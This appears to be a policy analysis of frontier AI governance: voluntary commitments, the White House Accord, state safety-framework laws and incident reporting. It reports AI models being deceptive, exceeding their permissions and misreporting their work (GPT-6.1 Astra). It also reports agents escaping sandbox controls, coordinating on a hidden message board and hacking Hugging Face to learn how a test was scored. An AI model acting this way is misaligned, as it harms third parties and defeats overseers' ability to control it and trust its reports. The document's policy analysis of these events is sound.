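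Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but by the late 1990s it had never expelled one for that reason. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

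In 2000, King and Lenox tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. They could do so because many chemical companies had not joined and federal law had required factories to report toxic emissions since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then used a regression to predict each facility's emissions from its size, separately for every sector and year. A facility's score was the standardised gap between its actual and predicted emissions, and a company's score was the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by production. This avoids penalising a company for being large or for making something unavoidably dirty.

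Companies that joined the programme tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in the same line of business. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where yearly changes typically varied by about 0.4. It was not significant in a stricter test that compared each company only with itself over time, but few companies joined or left during the period, so that test had little data to draw on.

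Once the analysis allowed for size, sector and other differences, non-members' yearly rate of reduction was about 11 percentage points higher after 1990 than in the years before the programme. Members' rate rose by less than 2 points. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it.

Other explanations are possible. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, or already done the easy work. The models explain only a small part of the variation between companies, and they don't measure accidents or worker safety. The industry as a whole also cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

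In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry's representatives replied that they had since replaced the programme's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and that they assess members clearly and impartially, often through third parties. INPO fits this description well, while the Responsible Care of the 1990s hardly fits it. However, two industries are a small sample, and these two differ in many other ways.

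### The Seoul commitments and Anthropic's pledge

AI developers began with promises closer to Responsible Care. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

Many of them met the deadline. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, and updates from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Only a few developers had published anything similar before the summits, so the deadline probably had some effect.

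Anyone can check whether a company has published a document, but it is much harder to check whether it has kept its promise to stop. The developer chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, so an outsider would rarely know if it had broken that promise. Chemical companies were also free to choose their own targets.

A company can also withdraw a promise openly. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

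There is a serious argument for this change. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, less careful developers will build the most capable models, and the public may be no safer. But every developer in a close race could make the same argument, and a close race is when a pledge to pause would matter most. This suggests that a company can't make such a pledge credibly on its own, however sincere it is. Anthropic at least announced the change, so people could stop relying on the old pledge.

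### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the broadest attempt so far to get American developers to make the same promises. President Trump signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. No one from Microsoft signed it.

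The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. The monitoring should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent models from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor each check that these controls work, and a board committee makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, but so far they have few. The accord provides for no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted, so one company's auditor might pass a control that another's would fail. INPO can embarrass a chief executive because it judges all the plants by the same standards, and six separate audits would be less effective at this.

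The accord has no penalties, but a company that ignored it might still face legal consequences. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns that regulators or private parties could treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. If the company sold shares to the public, the Securities and Exchange Commission might treat it as a misstatement to investors. Customers could also write the accord's terms into their contracts. These claims are hypothetical, and they would be easier to pursue if the promises were more precise, because a court can establish whether a company hired an auditor more easily than whether its controls were adequate.

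On 3 December, the White House announced dates for these steps. CNA reported that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They would have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to hold the board committee's first meeting by the same day. The dates make the accord easier to check than a general promise, but none had passed at the start of December.

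### GPT-6.1 Astra

The strongest evidence for trusting developers is that they sometimes hold back models without being ordered to. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and build into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In the internal tests that led to the decision, it was more deceptive than its predecessor, went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform, and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

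Earlier that month, OpenAI had also halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had taken further precautions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The halt followed a training run on 20 September in which an agent got around the controls meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company ended the run about two and a half hours later.

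These decisions went further than the repairs that followed government tests in 2025. OpenAI gave up a planned product launch in a highly competitive market, and no public account suggests that a regulator told it to. This is evidence against the claim that companies never put safety ahead of a release.

It is less clear how far the case generalises. Customers don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so the flaws were a commercial problem as well as a danger. Jain described a trade-off between making the model persist with difficult tasks and keeping it within its authority, which is partly a question of product quality. OpenAI also already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, which it had released with restrictions despite rating its cyber capability "critical". The company may have had good reasons for treating the two models differently, but it alone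 set the standard for release.

OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, the government had forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June, and SB 53 required large developers to follow their published frameworks. The decision became public one day before the White House Accord. These circumstances make the case a poor guide to what a company would do without the threat of regulation, though they don't prove that OpenAI acted out of fear.

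### Which of INPO's conditions hold for AI

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more optimistic about industry bodies. They argue that voluntary initiatives can draw on developers' existing expertise and resources without overburdening them. They find that industry bodies were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power, and that AI industry bodies could learn from them. Their recommendations are mainly for the Frontier Model Forum, which four leading developers founded in 2023 to share research and good practice, and a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute set up.

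Simpson and colleagues are right about expertise. Governments have struggled to hire people who understand frontier models, and an industry body could borrow them from its members. But the choice of industries favours their conclusion. The NRC can shut down a reactor and the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an airline, so both industries' good safety records may come from combining self-policing with a strong regulator. Responsible Care also had expert companies, but it had no inspector and no regulator to back its codes. Simpson and colleagues also make two recommendations to national regulators, so they don't claim that industry can do the job alone. It is unclear whether an industry body would achieve much before a strong regulator exists.

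INPO's members cared about one another's safety because another accident anywhere in the country could have turned the public against all of them. AI developers share a reputation at least in politics. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed in 2026 that their models had reached outside systems during tests, and such incidents strengthen the case for regulating all developers. But customers can tell one chatbot from another, and a company may gain business from a competitor's scandal. When Anthropic had to suspend its two models in June, the other developers could keep selling theirs.

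A shared reputation can also encourage companies to improve their image instead of their conduct. King and Lenox pointed out that chemical companies, which had joined together to protect their image, could do so by changing what people thought of pollution instead of reducing it. AI developers could likewise spend more on persuading the public that their models are safe than on making them safe.

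Competition is a larger obstacle. Most American utilities in 1979 were local monopolies whose prices the states regulated, so a utility lost no business when its engineers helped a neighbouring plant. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers. RAND, a research organisation, cited competitive pressure as a reason to doubt that developers' voluntary security commitments would be adequate, and Anthropic's revised pledge refers explicitly to the same pressure.

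Airlines compete hard on fares and routes but still share information about hazards. An airline gains little by being less safe, because regulators enforce a minimum standard and a crash frightens every airline's passengers. AI developers might also share some information. Sharing a method for keeping an agent off the internet during a test, for example, probably gives away little of commercial value. An agreement to delay a release is much harder, because each company gains by breaking it while the others keep it. Such an agreement might also breach antitrust law, an obstacle the chemical association faced too.

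Six companies signed the White House Accord, far fewer than belong to either INPO or the chemical association, which should make it easier for them to notice when one of them cheats. But INPO covers every American power reactor, whereas the accord leaves out Microsoft, smaller developers and every company in China. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, nuclear operators created a worldwide association to share lessons. AI developers have no equivalent that inspects its members.

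The condition AI most clearly lacks is a regulator to back up peer inspection. The federal testing centre can't block a release, and state officials can punish a company for breaking its own framework but can't decide whether a model is safe enough. The Commerce Department did stop two models in June, but it published no criteria, so a peer inspector wouldn't know which findings to report or what would follow. Trump also said when he signed the accord that AI companies should police themselves, which makes a threat of regulation less believable. The European Commission can order a model off the European market and might be these companies' closest equivalent to the NRC, but it hasn't yet used that power against any of them.

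An INPO for AI could still begin before such a regulator exists. The six companies could agree on one set of standards by the end of January, appoint the same inspectors, and have the results presented to all their boards together. That would give the accord some of the peer pressure it lacks. The hardest part would be choosing the inspectors. INPO can borrow an engineer from one utility to inspect another because the engineer would learn little of commercial value there, but an OpenAI researcher who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things of great value to OpenAI. The inspectors would probably have to be permanent staff who agreed not to work for a developer for some years after leaving, and few qualified people would accept those terms.

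## What state laws make developers publish

A company can drop a voluntary promise whenever it likes, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause development, but laws in California, New York and Illinois now attach legal consequences to some of these promises. The laws require a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and give reasons for any important change, though the developer still decides what the framework promises.

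### Three laws from one template

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025) introduced the "trust but verify" approach, and SB 53 turned part of it into law three months later. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill before it became law.

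In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex. It replaced most of the Act with California's text and removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. The final version also omits the outside audits included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

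Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law also copies most of its text from California's, but adds a yearly outside audit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes a narrower Connecticut law about reporting risks inside companies.

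The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's amended RAISE Act (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California |
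| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The same | The same |
| Safety framework | Published and reviewed yearly | The same, but must describe practices "in detail" | The same as California |
| Release report | With each new or substantially modified model | The same | The same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
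| Statement of owners and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Receiving agency | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

Illinois will probably require developers to publish release reports from 2027, though lawyers disagree about the date. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives 1 January 2028, but the Act sets that date only for the framework and the audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the Act as a whole takes effect a year earlier. The date matters little to a company that already publishes these reports for California.

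In New York and Illinois, a large developer will not be allowed to develop or operate a frontier model without filing a statement of its owners and contacts and paying a share of the agency's costs. The requirement resembles a licence, except that the developer doesn't have to show that its model is safe. Officials will at least learn from the statements which companies they are supposed to oversee, and both states will publish the list.

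### Who the laws cover

All three laws apply above 10^26 operations of training. A developer can estimate its total in advance with a common rule of thumb:

training computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate the correction, which gives the 6 in the formula. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only these "active" ones.

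Training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. With 200 billion active parameters and the same data, the total is 4.8 × 10^25, less than half the threshold.

The smaller model could still be covered, because the laws also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training program reinforces what worked. If the developer used another 5.3 × 10^25 operations on this later training, the total would be 1.01 × 10^26, which is enough for the model to be covered.

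The statutes count the computation used to train a model, but they don't mention the computation another model used to produce its training material. This may be a gap, because a developer can use a large model to write training material for a small one, which may then perform much better than its size suggests.

A start-up that adapts someone else's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer in California or New York, because the definition is based on the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use. Under the interpretation in Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the laws cover any developer whose models people in the three states can use, wherever the developer is based.

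The revenue test protects small companies from paperwork they can't afford, but revenue is a poor measure of how much money an AI company has. A new developer could raise several billion dollars and train a model well above the threshold while having almost no sales. It would have to publish a short release report and report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or face the main fines, which apply only to large developers.

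### Why a fixed number ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, though it could be anywhere from five to fourteen. At the eight-month rate, a developer could use 1.25 × 10^25 operations by the start of 2028 to match a 2026 model trained at the threshold. That is enough computation to train a model with roughly 50 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. No state law would cover the new model, even if it was as dangerous as the 2026 one.

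Rising spending on training, by contrast, will push more models over the threshold. Mondaq cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be well behind the best models of their time. A fixed threshold will therefore miss some small, capable models and cover some large, ordinary ones. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, so it will take longer for capable models to fall below it, but it will cover more ordinary ones.

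California's legislature expected the definitions in SB 53 to need updating, so the law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check that it does. But the department can only recommend, so the training compute threshold stays at 10^26 operations until the legislature votes to change it.

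Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in a June 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, based on features of the company, such as its total spending on AI research and development. They argued that many of the dangers depend more on the organisation than on any single model. A company with poor security can lose any of its models to thieves, and one with weak internal controls may let an unreleased system do too much. A spending threshold would also cover well-funded start-ups with no revenue. It would miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, but a compute threshold of 10^26 operations would often miss that company too.

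New York's original bill had a second condition, that the computation for a model cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState. That condition would have become outdated sooner than a limit on computation alone, because the price of each operation also tends to fall.

A threshold based on capability, like the classified one in Executive Order 14409, tracks danger more closely than spending does. But a developer learns whether a model crosses it only after training and testing, so it can't trigger duties that should begin during training, such as protecting the model's files from theft. Somebody also has to keep the test up to date. The two approaches fit together well. Spending could determine which companies need a framework and basic security, and capability tests could determine which of their models need closer scrutiny.

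### What goes into a safety framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten topics. The most important are the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how the company tests whether a model has reached them, and what safeguards it adds if so. For example, a framework might set a threshold at the ability to give a person with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. It would also name the tests for that ability and the protections the company would require before release.

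The developer must also explain how it reviews these results before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must describe how it uses outside assessors, secures unreleased model files, responds to incidents, and manages the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. The remaining topics are recognised standards, updates to the framework, and the internal governance that makes sure staff follow it.

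California and Illinois require a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic. A company could probably meet the requirement on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses them. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same topics. Its new office can write rules to implement the Act and could, in principle, reject a framework that mostly states good intentions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail as one of the choices California still has to make.

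Developers must also follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer skips a test that its framework requires before release, it has broken the law even if the model is harmless. A developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

But this gives companies a reason to be vague, because specific promises carry more legal risk. A developer that promises four weeks of testing by at least two outside groups breaks the law if it stops after three weeks. It would be hard to prove that a developer had broken a promise of "appropriate testing".

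A developer can also change its standard without an official's approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish it with a justification within 30 days of making it. A company could therefore weaken a safeguard, release a model under the new standard, and publish the change and the justification afterwards.

American nuclear operators have less freedom to make changes. Under NRC rules, a plant's owner needs the agency's approval before changing equipment or procedures described in its safety analysis, unless the change passes a set of tests. One test is that the change doesn't increase the likelihood of an accident by more than a minimal amount. The states couldn't copy this directly because they have never approved developers' original frameworks and have no agreed way of measuring how a change affects the risk. But they could require a developer to publish any weakening of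 its framework 30 days before it took effect. This would be a very small burden on a careful company and would give officials and employees time to object.

### Release reports and internal use

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report need only include the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework.

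Major developers were already publishing most of this in "system cards", the technical documents that accompany their models, and they can comply with the laws by publishing a system card that contains the required information. The main change for them is that leaving out any of that information can now be illegal. Each developer also explains in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, so it has some control over how often it must publish.

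A company can publish the report at the same time as it releases the model, so outsiders can't use it to prevent a bad release. The report is more useful for comparing the company's claims with what users and researchers find later. Companies may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

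Developers do not have to publish a release report for a model they keep internal. For example, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish a report on GPT-6.1 Astra, even though OpenAI shelved the model because of its flaws. Yet a company can use an internal model for months to write software or do research, and that model may have fewer safeguards than one that customers use.

California requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to see the summary, and the public can't obtain it through a records request.

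This could be the most valuable of the required documents, because it can reveal something that no customer or journalist could discover. But its value depends heavily on the developer, because the duty covers "any assessment" and a company that assessed little would have little to send, although its framework must describe how it assesses internal use. SB 53 also gives the office no express right to see the full assessment behind a summary. In California the developer may choose a different schedule as long as it is reasonable, whereas in New York and Illinois the state must agree to it. Three months is also a long wait, because a company can train and start using a new model in that time.

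### Frameworks before and after January 2026

The frameworks were not very good just before SB 53 took effect. In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French research group, published grades for twelve companies' frameworks, using 65 criteria based on how other dangerous industries manage risk. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so developers could have improved considerably just by copying one another.

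Nearly all of the companies had the same three gaps. They did not quantify the risk they would accept, name a capability at which they would pause development, or search systematically for risks nobody had identified. SB 53 requires none of these steps, so a developer could address all ten topics in the statute and still have all three gaps. The grades depend on SaferAI's view of good risk management, and a company with a poor document might still have careful engineers.

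Since then, at least two large developers have written documents specifically for the state laws. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document. OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. Mondaq describes OpenAI's framework as voluntary but expressly designed to match the requirements of all three states. OpenAI also endorsed the Illinois bill.

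This is fairly strong evidence that the laws changed what companies write, but there is less evidence that they changed how companies behave. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* observed that much of SB 53 codifies practices that the major companies already claimed to follow. A company with two documents can also keep its most ambitious promises in the voluntary one, where breaking them is less risky. The ban on misleading statements limits this tactic because it covers anything a developer says, in any setting, about how it manages catastrophic risk.

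A dispute in February 2026 shows the benefits and limits of SB 53. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having "high" cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against the model acting on its own, and that OpenAI had broken the law by leaving them out. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

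Without a published framework, the group would have had no text to compare with OpenAI's conduct, and without SB 53 it could have complained only about a broken promise. But the argument depended on what OpenAI had meant by its own sentence. A regulator can settle the meaning of an unclear rule it wrote, whereas here OpenAI had written the rule and was also the best source on what it meant.

The most useful next study would repeat SaferAI's grading, with the same 65 criteria, on the documents companies wrote for the state laws. Higher scores for precision would suggest that legal duties improve frameworks. If companies covered more topics but in vaguer language, that would support the worry about incentives. A further comparison will be possible from January, because New York's Act requires more detail from many of the same companies.

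### What disclosure did in other fields

The best-known American example is the Toxics Release Inventory, the source of the emissions data that King and Lenox used to study chemical companies. Congress created it in 1986, two years after the Bhopal disaster. The reporting law requires factories above a certain size to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, but it doesn't limit those releases. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures.

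The first figures, published in June 1989, surprised investors. The economist James Hamilton found that companies on the list lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose shares had fallen most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half over the following decade.

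The inventory's record has serious weaknesses. Factories may estimate their releases and don't have to measure them. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show the reductions that companies had reported. Lori Bennear found that up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts might be due to factories dropping below the threshold for reporting a chemical, after which the data no longer included their remaining pollution. Other environmental laws also became stricter in the same years, so disclosure can't explain all of the real decline.

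The problem with thresholds could easily appear in AI. If a developer replaced a model trained using 1.2 × 10^26 operations with an equally capable one trained using 9 × 10^25, fewer models would be covered, but the public would be no safer.

Drinking water provides clearer evidence. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to report contaminants and violations to their customers each year, and larger suppliers had to mail the report to every household. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts and estimated that the mailing requirement reduced the larger suppliers' violations by 30 to 44 percent. They used smaller suppliers as a comparison, so a general improvement in water treatment is less likely to explain the result.

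Both cases are encouraging for AI disclosure, but the state AI laws don't yet create the conditions under which those disclosures worked. A pound of benzene is the same at every factory, so an investor or a neighbour can rank the factories. AI developers choose their own tests and thresholds, and a "high" risk at one company may be a "medium" risk at another. Illinois's requirement for machine-readable summaries will make the reports easier to collect, but the results won't be comparable unless developers run some of the same tests. The water suppliers also had to meet legal limits on contaminants, and their customers could learn whether they had exceeded them. A reader of an AI framework can learn at best whether a company has broken the rules it set for itself.

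### Transparency without a safety floor

The main argument for disclosure is that detailed safety rules would soon be out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. In 2024, the US institute tested OpenAI's o1 on a set of cybersecurity exercises. If a law had made those exercises the official test, it would reveal little about models that can now take over a whole simulated network.

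Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* adds that a narrow law leaves companies room to experiment while giving the state the data it needs. It prefers SB 53 to SB 1047 for this reason, but warns that the law's value will depend on how well the state carries it out. *Trust but Verify* similarly supports SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, which it expects to go further. If nobody yet knows which safeguards work best, letting six companies try different ones and making them publish the results has some value.

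Critics reply that a company can comply fully and still be reckless. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reserved the right in its framework to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protection. SB 53 does not forbid such a clause if the company discloses it and follows the rest of the framework. The legislature wrote in its findings that public safety would depend partly on developers taking "due care", but it did not make due care a legal duty. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

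The critics are right that the laws set no minimum level of safety. Whether they should set one depends on how much regulators already know. A limit on how much help a model may give with biology would be hard to defend, because experts disagree about how to measure that help and what level is dangerous. But a law could set some minimum requirements without settling this, such as requiring every large developer to test its models without safeguards before release, to name at least one result that would stop a release, and to announce any weakening of its framework in advance. These rules would probably go out of date slowly, since they leave the choice of tests and safeguards to the company.

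New York's office can add reporting and publication requirements without a new law, so it could ask developers to state their stopping points in a common form and report results on a few shared tests. Companies would then find it harder to be vague, and readers could begin to compare them. But the office's power to write disclosure rules probably doesn't let it decide which results are acceptable. For that, the legislature would have to restore something like the ban on dangerous releases that it removed in March.

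## Incident reporting and whistleblower protection

All three state laws require developers to report incidents to officials. But California's law, the only one in force so far, defines a reportable incident so narrowly that OpenAI probably had no duty to report the best-known AI accident of 2026.

### What a developer must report

In SB 53, the California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident:

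- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

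Only the clause on deception covers a warning sign, because the others require harm that has already happened. If thieves stole a model that could help them make a biological weapon, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to an injury.

New York and Illinois copied most of California's text, but the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed defined incidents much more broadly. It covered the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls, and a model acting without a user's request, if the event was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A later amendment dropped that definition.

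In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that the Act doesn't define "discover". A company might count from the first alarm or from the day its investigators are sure what happened, which may be weeks later. New York allows only 72 hours. But when Governor Hochul signed New York's Act, her office said the period would start when the developer determined that an incident had occurred, so a slow investigation could still delay the report.

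California has a shorter deadline for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The stolen model in the example above wouldn't trigger this deadline either, even if the thieves had announced an attack for the next day, because the theft doesn't count as a critical safety incident.

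### What happens to a report

Ordinary reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which also coordinates the response to disasters such as fires and earthquakes. A report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer can choose to add later findings. The Act does not require the developer to report the cause of the incident or what it has changed since.

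Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public. It can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The public can't obtain the reports through a records request. The Act does not direct Cal OES to investigate an incident or to warn other developers about it.

The office at first offered only contact details for reporting incidents and later opened an online portal. Its web page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to the portal but doesn't give the number of reports received. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and will contain only anonymous, combined information. If it lists no incidents, readers won't know whether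 no serious incidents happened or whether some happened but fell outside the definition.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. City & State PA (2026) reported that the models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production database. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

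The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

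Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its systems on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day.

The models were under test, but that alone didn't exempt OpenAI from reporting. SB 53 covers unreleased frontier models, and the reporting form includes a question about internal use. Whether OpenAI had to report depends on the four clauses of the law's definition of a reportable incident.

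The clause on weights doesn't cover this attack. The models broke into another company's systems, and there is no public sign that anyone stole OpenAI's weights or was injured.

The models' behaviour fits the clause on catastrophic risk, but the harm does not. The statutory definition includes a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and an escape from the developer's control, but it also requires a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Hugging Face reported nothing on that scale. A lawyer could argue that a catastrophic risk can materialise in part and cause a smaller harm. That would make the breach reportable but leave the numerical thresholds with little purpose.

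OpenAI clearly lost control of its models, but the clause on loss of control again requires death or injury.

The clause on deception is the hardest to apply because it is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI. Escaping through a software flaw defeats a control but does not necessarily deceive anyone, and the agents used the stolen credentials against Hugging Face, not OpenAI. The message board is better evidence of deception, especially if the agents hid it from OpenAI's monitors. The clause's exemption for evaluations does not cover this case, because it is limited to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. A coordinated attack by 700 agents on a real company is fairly good evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

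OpenAI probably didn't have to report the breach, though a cautious lawyer might have advised reporting it under the deception clause. The state government seems to have had similar doubts, since in September Governor Newsom asked for recommendations on extending the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) said the law set a high bar for reporting.

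If the law did apply and the clock started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report. It made its public announcement two weeks before that, so the state would not have learned of the escape any sooner under the law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of the escape, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If the first sign came on 11 July and counted as discovery, the deadline would have been 26 July.

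### Other incidents in 2026

Bonta's lawsuit suggests that the Hugging Face breach was one of many failures. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI identified these incidents itself, and most may have been minor. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

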